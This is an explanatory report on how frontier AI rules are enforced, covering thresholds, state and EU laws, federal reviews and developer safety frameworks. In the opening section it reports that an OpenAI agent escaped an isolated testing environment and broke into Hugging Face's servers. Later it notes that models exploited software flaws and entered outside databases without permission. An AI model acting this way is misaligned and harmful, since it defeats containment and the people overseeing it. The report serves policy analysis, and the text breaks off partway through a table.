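# Putting Frontier AI Rules into Practice: Enforcement, Government Reviews and Developer Safeguard Commitments

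## How a rule for frontier AI goes from announcement to practice

Frontier AI regulation consists of the laws, government decisions and company promises that apply to the most capable general-purpose AI models. Almost all of it dates from 2023 or later, and officials first used the stronger powers against named companies in 2026.

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. A frontier model from 2023 is well behind the frontier today. The same model can write software, answer scientific questions and operate a computer because its developer trained it on a broad range of data, not for one job. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the Center for American Progress says that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the clear leaders, and that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot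 AI also build such models.

A safeguard is a technical or organisational measure against misuse, theft or dangerous behaviour of a model. To limit misuse, developers can train a model to refuse requests for help with a biological weapon. They can also add a classifier, a separate AI system that screens requests and answers and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. To protect against theft, they can secure the model's weights, the numbers set during training that make up the model. Developers also need safeguards against harm that no user asked for. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its AI agents had escaped an isolated testing environment and broken into the servers of another AI company, Hugging Face, as Boone (2026) recounts in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*.

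For a rule to put safeguards in place, someone has to decide that it covers a given company, check the model or the records, and act if the safeguards are missing.

### Commitments, duties and orders

Rules for frontier developers take three legal forms, which differ mainly in who can act when a developer breaks them.

A voluntary commitment is a company's promise to do something that no law requires. AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), an archive copy of a White House fact sheet, lists what seven companies promised President Biden, including security testing before release, protection of unreleased weights, and public reports on what their systems can and cannot do. The fact sheet names no penalty and no body to check on the companies. The administration said it would keep reminding the companies of their responsibilities and take "decisive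 action". It also said it would develop an executive order and pursue bipartisan legislation, but these were plans for later rules, not ways to enforce the promises. Journalists, customers, investors and the companies' own staff are left to enforce them.

A statutory duty comes from a legislature and binds everyone who meets the law's definition. The main American example is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, whose text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Developers of frontier models with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a safety framework, which sets out the dangers the company tests for, the level of danger at which it acts and the action it takes. A company that breaks its own framework, makes a materially false statement about it or fails to report a serious incident faces a civil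 penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for that penalty. The company still writes most of its framework itself, as it would a voluntary promise, but the law now requires the company to follow it.

An administrative order is a decision by a government agency, under its existing powers, that binds a particular company or transaction. It needs no new law and can take effect the day the company receives it. The company can then comply, apply for a licence or go to court. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used its export-control powers to issue such an order against two Anthropic models. A presidential executive order, by contrast, is mainly an instruction to federal agencies. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed ten days before the export controls, set up a voluntary scheme for government review of models before release and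 expressly states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing.

In practice the forms overlap. The Center for American Progress, a critic of the Trump administration, argues that the export controls made the voluntary scheme "voluntary" in name only. Its best evidence is that two weeks after the controls, OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. OpenAI said the government had asked, but the Center is inferring from the timing that the company agreed out of fear of similar treatment. A promise can also gain legal force through older laws against deceiving the public. California Attorney General Rob Bonta is now suing OpenAI, alleging in part that its safety assurances were deceptive, Boone reports.

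### Five stages

A headline that a government "now regulates" frontier AI may refer to a speech, a law that takes effect next year, or a fine. Asking which of five stages the rule has reached helps tell these apart.

| Stage | What has happened | Evidence that shows it |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | A government or company has made the rule public | The text, with its date and the names of those who issued or signed it |
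| In force | The rule binds someone today | The final text and its start date, and no unmet condition, repeal or court order in the way |
| Applied to a named developer | An official has used the rule on a particular company | A letter, subpoena, licence decision, penalty or court complaint that names both the company and the rule |
| Complied with | The developer does what the rule requires | Test results, logs or records that an outsider can compare with the text |
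| Effective | Events differ from what would have happened without the rule | A comparison with the developer's earlier conduct, or with similar developers outside the rule |

Parts of a law may not be in force even after the governor signs it. The part of SB 53 that provides for a plan for a public computing cluster, CalCompute, becomes operative only when the legislature votes money for it. Whether a voluntary commitment is in effect depends on whether the company has adopted it and whether any deadline in it has passed.

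At the third stage, the evidence has to concern the specific rule in question. The suit that Bonta filed against OpenAI on 16 November 2026 applies state law to a frontier developer. But *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* (Barmann, 2026) gives the legal grounds as public nuisance and the state's Unfair Competition Law, both general laws that long predate frontier AI. News of the suit is therefore not enough to show that the state has enforced SB 53.

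Whether a company complies with a rule is harder to observe than whether the rule applies, because most of the relevant facts are internal to the company. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a brief from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, mainly objects that the law holds companies to their own commitments but includes no systematic way to verify that they keep them, so the Attorney General must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and suspicion. The brief argues against copying the law nationally and says little about what the law does provide. For instance, large developers must send the state regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, and may not retaliate against safety staff who report violations. Neither provision requires inspections, however, so the absence of a reported violation under SB 53 is weak evidence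 of compliance.

Compliance also doesn't show that a rule made a difference. The California legislature found, in the opening of SB 53, that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily. A framework that one of those companies published in 2026 is evidence that it complied with the duty to publish, but very weak evidence that the duty changed its behaviour. The stages can also happen out of order. A company that expects a rule may change its plans before the rule binds it.

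A rule can stall after it is announced. At the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, four major developers agreed to open their systems to testing before deployment. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cited a Politico report from late April 2024 that three of the four had yet to give the UK's testing institute the access they had agreed to. They may have given it later, but for the five months or so between the summit and the report, nobody had the power to demand it. When Computer Weekly asked the responsible ministry whether voluntary commitments were enough in that case, the ministry replied that the latest agreements "speak for themselves".

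### Who holds which power

Six kinds of public body come up again and again in the enforcement of these rules.

- CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the US Commerce Department, tests frontier models, including before release, under agreements with their developers. It cannot compel a developer to take part.
- BIS, the Bureau of Industry and Security, also in the Commerce Department, runs US export controls. It can require a licence for an export, refuse to grant one, and impose the requirement on a single company by private notice, known as an "is informed" letter.
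- UK AISI, the UK AI Security Institute, evaluates frontier models for the British government and, like CAISI, depends on developers for access to unreleased ones.
- The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU AI Act. The Commission can demand information, evaluate a model and fine its developer.
- California's Office of Emergency Services receives reports of serious incidents and confidential summaries of risk assessments under SB 53. It can pass incident reports to other authorities but cannot impose penalties.
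- State attorneys general, the chief legal officers of the US states, can investigate companies and sue them, both under frontier AI laws and under general consumer law.

In the United States and Britain, the officials who know most about the models have little power to compel anyone. Officials at BIS and in the attorneys general's offices have that power, but they must get much of their technical evidence from others, often from the company under investigation. The EU has given one body the power both to test models and to impose fines.

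### From the first promises to the first enforcement acts

The White House announced commitments from seven companies on 21 July 2023. The next large set came on 21 May 2024, at the AI summit in Seoul. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists sixteen initial signatories, including France's Mistral AI, South Korea's Naver and China's Zhipu.ai. The Seoul commitments went further than the White House ones. Each company agreed to set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable, publish a safety framework before the following summit in France, and, "in the extreme", not develop or deploy a model whose risks it could not keep below the thresholds. The companies could change their approach later if they publicly explained the change.

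The EU enacted its AI Act in June 2024. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a much stricter bill than SB 53, in September 2024. One of SB 1047's most controversial provisions would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. Newsom commissioned an expert study, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which recommended a "trust but verify" approach. He signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes it as the first enforceable US framework for the most advanced AI systems. New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, that December. Illinois had also enacted one by the time the American Enterprise Institute published *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), bringing the total to three states.

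*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine frontier AI frameworks by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), finds that the most burdensome state proposals failed while those close to existing industry practice became law. The effects of these laws are hard to detect because companies already do most of what they require. Illinois's law is a partial exception because it requires developers to use third-party evaluators, a requirement that legislators in California and New York considered and dropped.

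At the federal level, however, an executive order of December 2025 created a task force to challenge state AI laws. The administration's interest in safety rose sharply in April 2026, when Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. According to CSIS, this was when the White House first considered government review before deployment. CAISI added testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to the ones it had with Anthropic and OpenAI.

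The June export controls were the year's first enforcement act. The EU sent its first formal requests to developers, and in September the White House reached a new accord with six companies, again voluntary. In California, Attorney General Bonta announced an investigation of the Hugging Face incident and then, around the end of September, served a subpoena on OpenAI, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). He sued the company in November. OpenAI has replied that the suit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. No court has yet ruled on Bonta's allegations.

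### The evidence dilemma

Much of this began with promises and disclosure rather than firm limits on what companies may build, partly because of industry pressure, which weighed on SB 1047. Another reason is what *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, calls the evidence dilemma. AI changes so fast that a government that acts early may lock in rules that do not work, but waiting for better evidence may leave people exposed to serious risks.

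SB 53 illustrates the first danger. It defines a frontier model as one trained using more than 10^26 computing operations, a threshold that can go out of date. The legislature evidently expected this, because it told the state's Department of Technology to review the definition every year, with the first recommendations due by 1 January 2027. The year after SB 53 passed illustrates the second danger. Ziosi and colleagues observe that risks that had been hypothetical became documented during that year, as models found and exploited unknown software flaws and got into outside databases without permission.

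SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by producing evidence. Companies, which hold most of the expertise, choose how to manage their risks and must disclose what they did. Public bodies then check the claims, and legislators use what they learn to write better rules. AEI's report likewise treats mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

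The plan depends on checking, which ARI finds missing. Ziosi and colleagues defend the approach but concede that California still has to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and make sure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. SB 53's definitions also limit what developers must report. Loss of control of a model is a reportable incident in its own right only if it causes death or bodily injury, so a developer could lose control of a model in a way others could learn from and, unless another category applied, not have to report it to the state. Evidence will also be slow to arrive, because the Office of Emergency Services does not have to start sending the legislature annual summaries of incidents until 1 January 2027.

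Another way to ease the dilemma is to act early but make the action easy to undo. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to give the president a clear but temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure and court review. A mistaken restriction would then expire or be overturned in court instead of staying in force for years. But even to use a temporary power, an official must have some evidence that the model is dangerous, and a judge must be able to examine that evidence.

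## Deciding which models and developers a rule covers

An official can demand evidence about a model only if a rule covers that model or its developer. Lawmakers decide what a rule covers based on training compute, developer size or what the model can do in tests, and several laws combine two of these. The Carnegie report *Trust but Verify* lists which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape how California manages AI risks for years.

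Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Laws write these large numbers as powers of ten. For example, 10^25 is a 1 followed by 25 zeros, and 10^26 is ten times as large.

### The current thresholds

| Rule | Models | Developers | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, models with "systemic risk" | Presumption above 10^25 operations; the Commission can designate others | Any size | In force |
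| California, SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | All developers of such models, with most duties only above $500 million in annual revenue | In force |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | Same as California | Same as California | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Same as California | Same as California | Takes effect 1 January 2027, with some duties from 2028 |
| US federal, Executive Order 14409 | Cyber capability above a classified threshold | Any developer that chooses to take part | Voluntary |

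The Digital Omnibus amendments to the AI Act did not change the EU figure. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, which follows the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, still lists 10^25. The legal test is whether a model has "high-impact capabilities", and compute above the threshold only creates a presumption that it does. A developer can contest the presumption with evidence about what the model can do, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. This power extends to models below the compute threshold, according to Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*.

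The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* sets out California's two tiers of developer. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model above the compute threshold. A "large frontier developer" also exceeds the revenue threshold, based on gross revenue in the preceding calendar year, including that of affiliates. An earlier version of the bill set the revenue threshold at $100 million, covered some models below the compute threshold and let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a developer by regulation. Legislators dropped all three provisions to address opposition, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. Changing the thresholds now takes a new law. The Department of Technology only makes recommendations, and in August 2026 the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions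 Code* listed none as filed.

New York began with different tests. A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* describes the version that the governor signed in December 2025, which required a compute cost above $100 million as well as 10^26 operations, and identified large developers by their total spending on compute. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes an amendment that replaced the test for developers' spending with a revenue test. The governor signed it on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), limits the law to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York and exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities. It also requires the state to publish a list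 of the large developers that have registered.

Illinois adopted the same two figures in its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The governor signed it on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The act's online text shows the compute threshold as "1026" instead of 10²⁶ because the superscript was lost.

### A worked example

A common approximation gives the compute of a training run from two numbers that the developer knows in advance:

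compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to correct it. Many large models use only some of their parameters for any one token, and for those models only the active parameters go into the formula.

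Take a model with 400 billion active parameters and 40 trillion training tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25

The initial training run's 9.6 × 10^25 operations are nearly ten times the EU threshold and 4% short of California's. Suppose the developer uses another 10^25 operations on later training, such as reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever succeeded. The total rises to 1.06 × 10^26, above California's threshold.

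The case therefore depends on whether later training counts. It does in California, New York and Illinois, because each definition includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications by the developer. The EU guidelines are similar. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*, the Commission treats a model as the same one from its first large pre-training run onwards, unless another company modifies it significantly.

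A developer this close to the threshold could not rely on the formula, whose error may well exceed 4%. It would need records of the operations its chips performed and legal advice on which ones to count. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many answers and then learns from them, and the state definitions leave open whether the computing used to generate those answers counts as training.

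The outcome changes again if a second company does the later training. California and New York define a frontier developer by the compute that the developer itself has used or intends to use. The first company used 9.6 × 10^25 operations and the second used 10^25, so on a plain reading neither is a frontier developer, even though the finished model took more than 10^26. An amendment in the Illinois General Assembly would have expressly made an unaffiliated company responsible for its modified version of a model if that company met the definition, but the final Illinois definition lacks this clause.

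In the EU, a company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. The second company in this example would stay well below that limit of 3.2 × 10^25. But the original model is already above the EU threshold, so its developer is still responsible for it.

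### Compute as a measure

Developers can work out early whether a compute threshold will apply to them. Large training runs need chips that a company must reserve in advance, so the EU expects developers to forecast when they will cross 10^25. They must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or expecting to, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. An inspector with the hardware records can check how much compute was used without judging whether the model is dangerous. California's legislature wanted these qualities too, and told the Department of Technology to prefer definitions that are simple, allow early answers and let people outside the company verify them. Without the records, though, outsiders can only estimate the compute, since companies often keep parameter and token counts secret.

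Compute is a much weaker guide to danger. Maldonado, in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, finds no strong technical basis for either figure. President Biden's 2023 executive order introduced 10^26 when no model on the market had reached it. xAI's Grok 3 became the first to do so in February 2025, and the research group Epoch AI projects about 30 notable models above the threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. A training threshold can also place two equally capable models under different rules. Better training methods let developers reach the same ability with less compute, and newer reasoning models do much of their computing when they answer a question, which the threshold doesn't count.

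The EU's lower threshold has the same problem. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 within months and that the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) reported that an internal Commission note had listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities. The threshold is unchanged in the July text.

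Covering too many models is easier to correct than missing a dangerous one that took little compute. The state revenue test already spares smaller companies most of the duties, and an EU developer can contest the presumption. The Commission can designate a dangerous model that the threshold misses, but the American states have no equivalent power, even though SB 53 acknowledges that smaller systems may pose risks in future, as ZwillGen's *California SB 53 and Other Developing AI Legislation* (2025) points out. A fixed threshold can also influence what companies build. Brookings reports that critics worry about thresholds creating a "regulatory cliff", and the developer in the example above could stay below the threshold by cutting its later training by more than half.

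### Developer size

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues for regulating the large companies that build the most powerful models instead of singling out models by their technical features. American regulators already focus on companies in finance and insurance, where risky products also change quickly. A rule that covers companies doesn't need a new definition each time training methods change, and a company's revenue is easier to verify than a model's danger.

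A revenue test can miss a new laboratory that spends a billion dollars of investors' money on a frontier model before it has many customers. In California, that laboratory would be a frontier developer but not a large one, so it would not have to publish a safety framework. Under New York's amending bill, the civil penalties for failing to publish documents or report incidents also apply only to large frontier developers, so smaller ones have duties but don't face those penalties. The test also lags, because a company whose revenue first passes $500 million in 2026 becomes large only in 2027. A small laboratory owned by a big conglomerate, however, qualifies as large at once because its affiliates' revenue counts.

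The industry group CCIA, which opposed both the California and New York bills, objected that they overlook models from smaller developers and the companies that modify models after release. Both criticisms are correct. The states combine a revenue test with a compute threshold, so neither covers a small company that builds a dangerous model with little compute.

### The federal capability test

The federal government measures danger more directly. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), required agencies to develop a classified benchmark of models' advanced cyber capabilities and a threshold above which a model is a "covered frontier model". The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) sets the threshold in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the President's science adviser, the head of the Cybersecurity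 and Infrastructure Security Agency and others. The definition doesn't include compute or revenue, so a small company's model trained with little compute can qualify.

The definition is also limited to cyber capability, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not qualify. The state laws cover both kinds of danger once a model passes the compute threshold.

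Because the test is secret, developers cannot train a model to score just below the threshold, but they also cannot predict the result. In June, the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* advised companies to start assessing whether their models might meet a threshold that did not yet exist. The order reduces this uncertainty by letting developers ask the government whether a model under development qualifies, and by allowing agencies to share assessments "as appropriate". But a company still gets its answer only once there is a model to test, after it has spent much of the money developing it. Outsiders also cannot check whether the NSA treats similar models alike.

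While government review remains voluntary, developers face little consequence for wrongly guessing whether a rule covers their model. Taft warns, however, that the benchmark may inform later regulation or procurement standards, which would make a secret threshold much harder to defend. Maldonado proposes that Congress have CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, develop a capability-based definition with industry and update it regularly. That would make coverage easier to predict, though CAISI would have to keep enough of the test secret to stop developers from training for it.

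### Distilled, open-weight and internal models

Distillation means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, which gives it much of the larger model's ability at a fraction of the cost. By the formula above, training a model with 30 billion active parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes 1.8 × 10^24 operations, well below every threshold, not counting any computing the larger model used to produce the training material. New York's original law covered distilled versions of frontier models if their compute cost more than $5 million. The March amendment removed this provision, and neither California nor Illinois has a similar one. Technology's Legal Edge notes that smaller variants of a general-purpose model remain general-purpose models in the EU, but that status brings only the basic duties. The Commission might have to designate the model for the heavier duties to apply.

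Other ways to shrink a model may have a different legal result from distillation. A distilled model is usually trained as a new model, whereas pruning removes parts of an existing model and quantisation stores its parameters less precisely. The large model's original training therefore arguably still counts towards the 10^26 threshold when it is pruned or quantised.

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, or weights, so that anyone can run or alter it. The state laws make no exception for such models. In New York and Illinois, "deploying" a model includes making it available for modification or copying, so publishing its weights counts as deployment.

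The federal framework of August 2026 takes the opposite approach. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* reports that companies can submit closed models voluntarily, and that the text expressly rules out any reading that would restrict open models after release. The White House does not plan to publish the framework, so the exact wording is hard to check. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former Biden adviser, told Axios that this treatment could help Chinese open-model companies. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy replied, in effect, that a voluntary pre-release scheme was never going to reach Chinese models such as Moonshot's Kimi K3. Hoefer is right about Chinese models, but the exclusion is harder to justify for American open models, whose developers might well cooperate. Review before release also matters more for these models, because nobody can recall weights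 once others have copied them.

Some models never leave the company that built them. The state definitions depend on training, so they cover a model that a developer uses only for its own research, and large developers must report on the risks of such use. The EU position is less clear. Bird & Bird explain that the Act applies once a developer places a model on the market, and the Act's definition, as given by artificialintelligenceact.eu, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before that point. But Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies that models they never release publicly may still fall under the Act. The federal order lets developers ask about models still under development, but it ties the timing of government access to a model's planned release to trusted partners, and a model kept inside the company has no such release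 date.

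## Writing safeguard commitments that can be checked

Under rules such as California's SB 53, much of what a developer must do comes from promises it wrote itself. How much an official, a journalist or a customer can check therefore depends on how the developer words those promises.

### The parts of a safety framework

Most promises in a safety framework commit the company to adding a safeguard if a model reaches a certain threshold. A complete promise names the danger, the threshold, the test, the safeguard, the person who decides and the procedure for changing the document. If the test is left out, the company can always conclude that its model falls short of the threshold. It can also drop the promise when it comes due if there is no procedure for changes.

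Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July and was still current in early December. One danger it covers is AI that automates AI research, because faster progress could bring every other danger sooner. Anthropic would reach the threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if it observed or expected AI progress at twice the earlier pace, plausibly because of automation.

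The policy includes an example of what "twice" means. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power and make their training methods three times as efficient, a ninefold gain in total. Gains multiply, so two normal years give an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), and progress at twice the pace means making that gain in one year, rather than an 18-fold gain.

Anthropic sets no fixed test for this threshold and judges the evidence itself. Once the threshold is crossed, the company commits to keeping central logs of all critical AI development, pursuing ambitious security projects and publishing its findings in Risk Reports that at least one outside expert reviews. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the risk assessment is good enough and whether to go ahead. If their case depends heavily on the risks that rivals' models pose anyway, the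 board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, must also approve. The same two executives propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. Anthropic must publish each new version, with a list of changes, by the day it takes effect.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a stock market filing of 10 November in which Anthropic said it had met this threshold, based on the models it expected and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, the company had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The statements can both be true, because the filing concerns the direction of the company's research rather than a single model. But neither gives a measurement that an outsider could compare with the 81-fold example.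 METR, an evaluation non-profit that had access to internal data, thought it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed an early warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

### Three frameworks and a draft code

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates in its second version from April 2025. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* appears below in its version of September 2025.

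| Part | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangers | Chemical and biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI that improves itself | Weapons of mass destruction; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; automated AI research; misaligned AI |
| Thresholds | A described ability for each danger | "High" and "Critical" levels | "Critical Capability Levels" |
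| Tests | Not fixed in advance; results and reasoning appear in Risk Reports every three to six months | Chosen by the company; results appear with each major model | Early-warning tests meant to raise an alert before a model reaches a level |
| Safeguards | At least the current protections for chemical and biological weapons; more logging, security and review for automated research | At High, before deployment; at Critical, during development too | Security measures, and a written safety case before general release |
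| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, sometimes with the board and Trust | Management, on the advice of an internal Safety Advisory Group | Internal governance bodies |
| Changes | Board approval after consulting the Trust, with a public change log | Company may relax safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable ones, but must say so publicly | Company revises it as the science develops |

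All three companies keep the final decision in-house. The Decoder points out that OpenAI's advisory group can only make recommendations. The companies also describe their thresholds in words and remain free to choose the tests. Anthropic gave up prespecified tests in October 2024 because they could miss new risks or raise false alarms, and because its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. Those are good reasons to update tests, but without prespecified tests, outsiders can't know in advance which result would make the company act.

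The safeguards can be just as open-ended. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique on a rationalist forum, complained that the document barely discussed tests and that OpenAI had not yet worked out its response to Critical capabilities. In August 2026, the company had early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the Critical level for cyberattacks. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the framework that month. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. The threshold did prompt stronger safeguards, but OpenAI was revising its rules while it was already developing the model that would test them.

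Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, from September 2026, sets rules for how models behave, whereas the frameworks govern what the company does. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), models must put human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. They must accept shutdown, and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and wants a revised version to guide development from 2027, so there is no compliance to check yet. Once a model has been trained on the code, outsiders could test some rules directly, for instance by setting a task that the model can finish only by breaking a rule.

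### Why Anthropic keeps two documents

The table shows no cyber threshold for Anthropic, although its models are among the best at hacking. The company covers cyberattacks in a second document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which it published in December 2025 to satisfy California's SB 53 and other laws. That framework also covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; sabotage by AI; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The Responsible Scaling Policy remains a voluntary statement of what the company considers best practice, even where that differs from the law. It uses "catastrophic risk" in the ordinary sense, while SB 53 defines the term.

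This arrangement lets Anthropic set ambitious goals without risking a fine each time it misses one, and rewrite the voluntary policy without affecting its legal compliance. But readers who find a promise in the voluntary policy, which is the better-known document, may wrongly assume that California can enforce it. When Anthropic announced the compliance framework, it wrote that the new law "ensures these commitments can't be abandoned quietly later". Two months later, the company openly withdrew its most famous commitment, which was in the voluntary policy.

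### The end of the pause commitment

Until February 2026, Anthropic described its policy as a public promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risks acceptable. Most readers took this to mean that it would pause if its safeguards fell behind. But the promise had an exception, which Williams and Freund trace through the policy's versions in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the governance institute GovAI. In 2023 the exception applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version also let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent protection. The exception was in a footnote, and Williams and Freund fault Anthropic for letting people believe that the promise was firm.

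Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. It argued in the new policy that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace. Its thresholds had also turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but those tests couldn't show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial was inconclusive, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Anthropic would later have needed some safeguards that one company could not achieve alone. The research organisation RAND had described the highest of its security levels, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, as "currently not possible". Finally, federal action on safety had been slow. Williams and Freund give another reason, which is that a company has an incentive not to admit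 it has crossed a threshold when crossing it could force the company to stop work.

The current policy commits Anthropic to delay in only two situations. In the first, Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model past the automated research threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. In the second, every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards and Anthropic's are weaker. The company says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too. It also concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies, and outsiders will know even less. The wording matters since November's filing because Anthropic now expects to pass the threshold, though it has said that its newest released model is not past it.

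Williams and Freund object that without the pause commitment Anthropic is more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would also have shown governments that the company took the danger seriously, whereas a report in which it admits high risk and defends the release would cause much less alarm. Rivals might weaken their own promises without copying the new Risk Reports. Even so, Williams and Freund came to a fairly positive view, because they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, it had not lowered any existing protection, and they preferred an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep.

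On 18 November 2026, harsher critics called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" in a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy non-profit. According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the signatories accuse the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cite the February decision. Judea Pearl, Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark signed the statement, and the organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. The signatures show that the change reduced trust in the company, but not whether it made Anthropic's models more dangerous.

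Twelve days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had already slowed down on its own. It had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help improve later ones. Amodei had himself recommended 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei as saying that six weeks is "very substantial" when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay weakens the argument that no company can realistically slow down alone, although the safeguards envisaged in the old policy might have taken far longer than six weeks.

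The new waiting period is also hard to check, because outsiders cannot see when training ends or when a model first helps with research. Verifying those dates would require evaluators with access much like an employee's, which Anthropic has begun to provide. The company can shorten the period without board approval, because Amodei set it out in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, and it has not been added to the policy.

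### Turning a vague promise into a checkable one

Many companies have promised something like "we will test models for dangerous capabilities before deployment". A company could keep that promise by asking a model a few questions just before release and ignoring the answers. The table shows a version of the promise that can be checked, for one danger, help with biological weapons. The numbers are invented.

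| Part | Commitment | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The company tests every new model before anyone outside can use it, and before it does unsupervised research inside the company | Release dates are public; internal use appears only in company logs |
| Test | 30 science graduates use the model with its safeguards off and 30 use only a search engine; outside biologists mark their plans for a harmless stand-in task | The published method, and confirmation from the biologists |
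| Threshold | The model passes only if the 90% confidence interval for the difference in average scores is entirely below 20 percentage points | Anyone can redo the calculation from the published scores |
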